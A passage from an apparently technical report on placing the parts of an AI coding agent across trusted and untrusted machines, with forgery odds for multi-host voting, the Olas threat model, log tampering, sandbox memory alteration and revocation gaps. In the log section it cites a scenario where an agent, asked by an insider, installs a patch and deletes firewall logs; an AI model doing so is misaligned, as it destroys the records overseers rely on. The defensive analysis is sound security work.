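or about 9 in a million. The next table compares three ways to use the hosts, assuming that malicious hosts coordinate their forgeries.

| Hosts per call | When the operator accepts a reply | Chance that a forgery could succeed on one call | Chance that a malicious host receives data during 50 calls |
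|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Always | 2.1% | 65% |
| 3 | When at least two agree | 0.13% | 96% |
| 3 | When all three agree | 0.0009% | 96% |

Requiring all three hosts to agree gives the best protection against forgery but lets a single malicious host block a call. About 6% of calls would include at least one such host and could stall.

The last column may be too optimistic, because a host can steal data without injecting code. In the same study, 4.2% of routers abused planted credentials. If hosts did so at the same rate, 50 single-host calls would have an 88% chance of reaching at least one bad host.

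These figures assume that each host's chance of being malicious is independent of the others. In practice, one person may register many machines, one IT department may run them all, or a poisoned update may affect everyone. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that such an update has reached the whole network, the chance of three malicious hosts is at least 1 in 1,000, more than a hundred times the figure of 9 in a million. Otherwise independent owners in one country could also all receive the same kind of legal demand. In 2023, the US government issued over 11,000 national security letters, which demand records and forbid the recipient from telling the customer.

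The calculation also assumes that honest hosts give comparable answers, but the same model can produce different text on different machines. Test counts and hashes of compiled programs are easier to compare. The operator could compare only the tool calls in a model's replies, but these may also differ between honest hosts when a bug can be fixed in more than one way.

Finally, the operator's own runtime is a better place to compare the answers than the coordinator, because a dishonest coordinator can ignore a disagreement or invent one.

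Repetition works for calculations but can cause harm when a tool call has side effects. If three hosts each send an invoice, the customer receives three. The operator can avoid this by having several hosts propose the action and the mediator carry it out once. Some services also accept a unique request number and ignore duplicates, which makes it safer to retry after a lost reply.

Olas is a system for autonomous agents registered on a blockchain. According to its *Threat model*, several machine owners, called operators, each run at least one copy of an agent. Typically, at most a third of the copies can be malicious if the agent is to keep running reliably, so four copies can tolerate one malicious copy and seven can tolerate two. If each copy independently has a 2.1% chance of being malicious, the chance of exceeding the limit is about 0.26% with four copies and 0.03% with seven.

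Olas's machine owners also lock a deposit for each copy. If a copy misbehaves, other copies can submit proof to the blockchain, which then takes the deposit. This deters theft only if the deposit is large enough. The person who manages the agent also pays a deposit, but Olas assumes that this person is honest.

The one-third rule doesn't protect secrets. If all seven copies hold a password, there is about a 14% chance that a malicious owner has it. Secure multiparty computation can avoid this by splitting a secret so that no single owner holds it, but it adds delays and network traffic and reduces how much work the network can do.

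### Logs, leftover copies and missed revocations

When the operator suspects a machine's owner of an attack, that owner controls much of the evidence. Investigators normally copy a compromised computer's disk, but the owner of a rented Mac can refuse or wipe the disk first, and can edit any log stored on the machine. The operator therefore needs records kept elsewhere, such as the runtime's copy of each request and reply, the broker's log and the deployment service's history.

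The Australian Signals Directorate recommends giving agents no write access to logs and holding any request to delete them until a person approves it. In one of its scenarios, an insider asks a software-update agent to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent does both. The recommended rules protect the log from the agent, but the machine's administrator can delete it without the agent's help. The tool host should therefore send each entry to the operator immediately. Even then, the log would contain only what the owner allowed the machine to report.

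Liu and colleagues tested an append-only log on the client's side, which gives the operator a record outside the router's control. Such a log could preserve an altered tool call but might not show who altered it if the reply passed through several companies.

Anthropic's separate session log lets a new copy of the agent runtime resume from the last event after a crash. After an attack, the operator should resume from a point before the suspect machine joined the task, because later events may include forged results.

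Customers who host their own sandboxes have to do some of the cleanup themselves. Anthropic's *Security model* for these sandboxes says that the company can't inspect the customer's software image, know for certain that a key has leaked, or delete session content that has reached the customer's machine. The program in the sandbox keeps a working copy of the agent's memory and normally deletes it at the end of a session. If the program stops abruptly, the copy remains, so the machine's owner could presumably keep it by cutting the power before the session ends.

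A command in the sandbox can also change the local working copy of read-only memory. Anthropic's servers reject changes to the stored version, but later tool calls in the same session will read the changed copy. The operator's stored memory would look correct afterwards, even though the agent had acted on false notes.

Anthropic checks a sandbox's service key on every request, so a revoked key stops working on the next call, but a machine in a disconnected factory doesn't receive revocations. Microsoft advises having such a machine enforce its rules locally and postpone risky operations when it lacks acceptable evidence. While the machine is offline, the length of its lease determines how long it can keep working after it is stolen. A seven-day lease lets the factory run for a week without a connection, but it also lets a thief use the machine for up to a week. The thief might get longer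 by turning back the clock, unless the machine has a time source they can't change.

If the software firm discovers that its rented Mac was malicious, it should stop sending work there and revoke the agent's access at the broker. It should also cancel every secret that appeared in a request to the Mac, and compare its live servers with its own source code and the deployment service's history. It can restore an earlier release, but it can't make its source code secret again. The government guidance recommends prioritizing reversibility and risk containment over efficiency.

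### Placing the parts of the coding agent

The same guidance says organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. The firm's agent can change live servers, so using it conflicts with that advice wherever it runs. The guidance suggests having several agents approve moderately risky actions, and having a person approve high-stakes actions as well. Agents on one owner's machine shouldn't count as independent approvers, because the owner could change all their answers.

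More specific US standards are still in development. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) project to show how existing identity standards could apply to agents. The proposal received over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the listing for a talk on NIST's next steps in November.

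The following table applies this section's reasoning to the firm's coding agent. An owned machine here means one kept in a locked room and administered only by trusted staff. The office workstation doesn't count as owned, although the firm paid for it, because the employee who uses it has administrator rights. It belongs with customer-owned servers because in both cases the firm knows who controls the machine but can't stop that person from tampering with it.

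| Part of the agent | Owned machine | Customer-owned server or office workstation | Attested server in a known data centre | Anonymous machine | Remaining risk in the best place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent runtime and session log | Best place | No | Acceptable | No | False tool results, or a break-in at the firm |
| Mediator and credential broker | Best place | No | Acceptable | No | Harmful actions that the rules permit |
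| Model working on private code | Best place, if the firm has the hardware | Only if the machine's owner may read the code, and with a check on every tool call | Acceptable | No | Mistakes by the model, or leaks through its web searches |
| Model working on public code | Best place | With a check on every tool call | Acceptable | With a check on every tool call | Mistakes by the model |
| Tests during development | Best place | Yes, if the firm repeats them before release | Acceptable | Public code only, with several owners and a repeat before release | Bugs that the tests miss |
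| Final tests, compilation and release | Best place | No | Acceptable, if a second machine produces the same hash | No | Poisoned packages, or a bad change that passes the tests |
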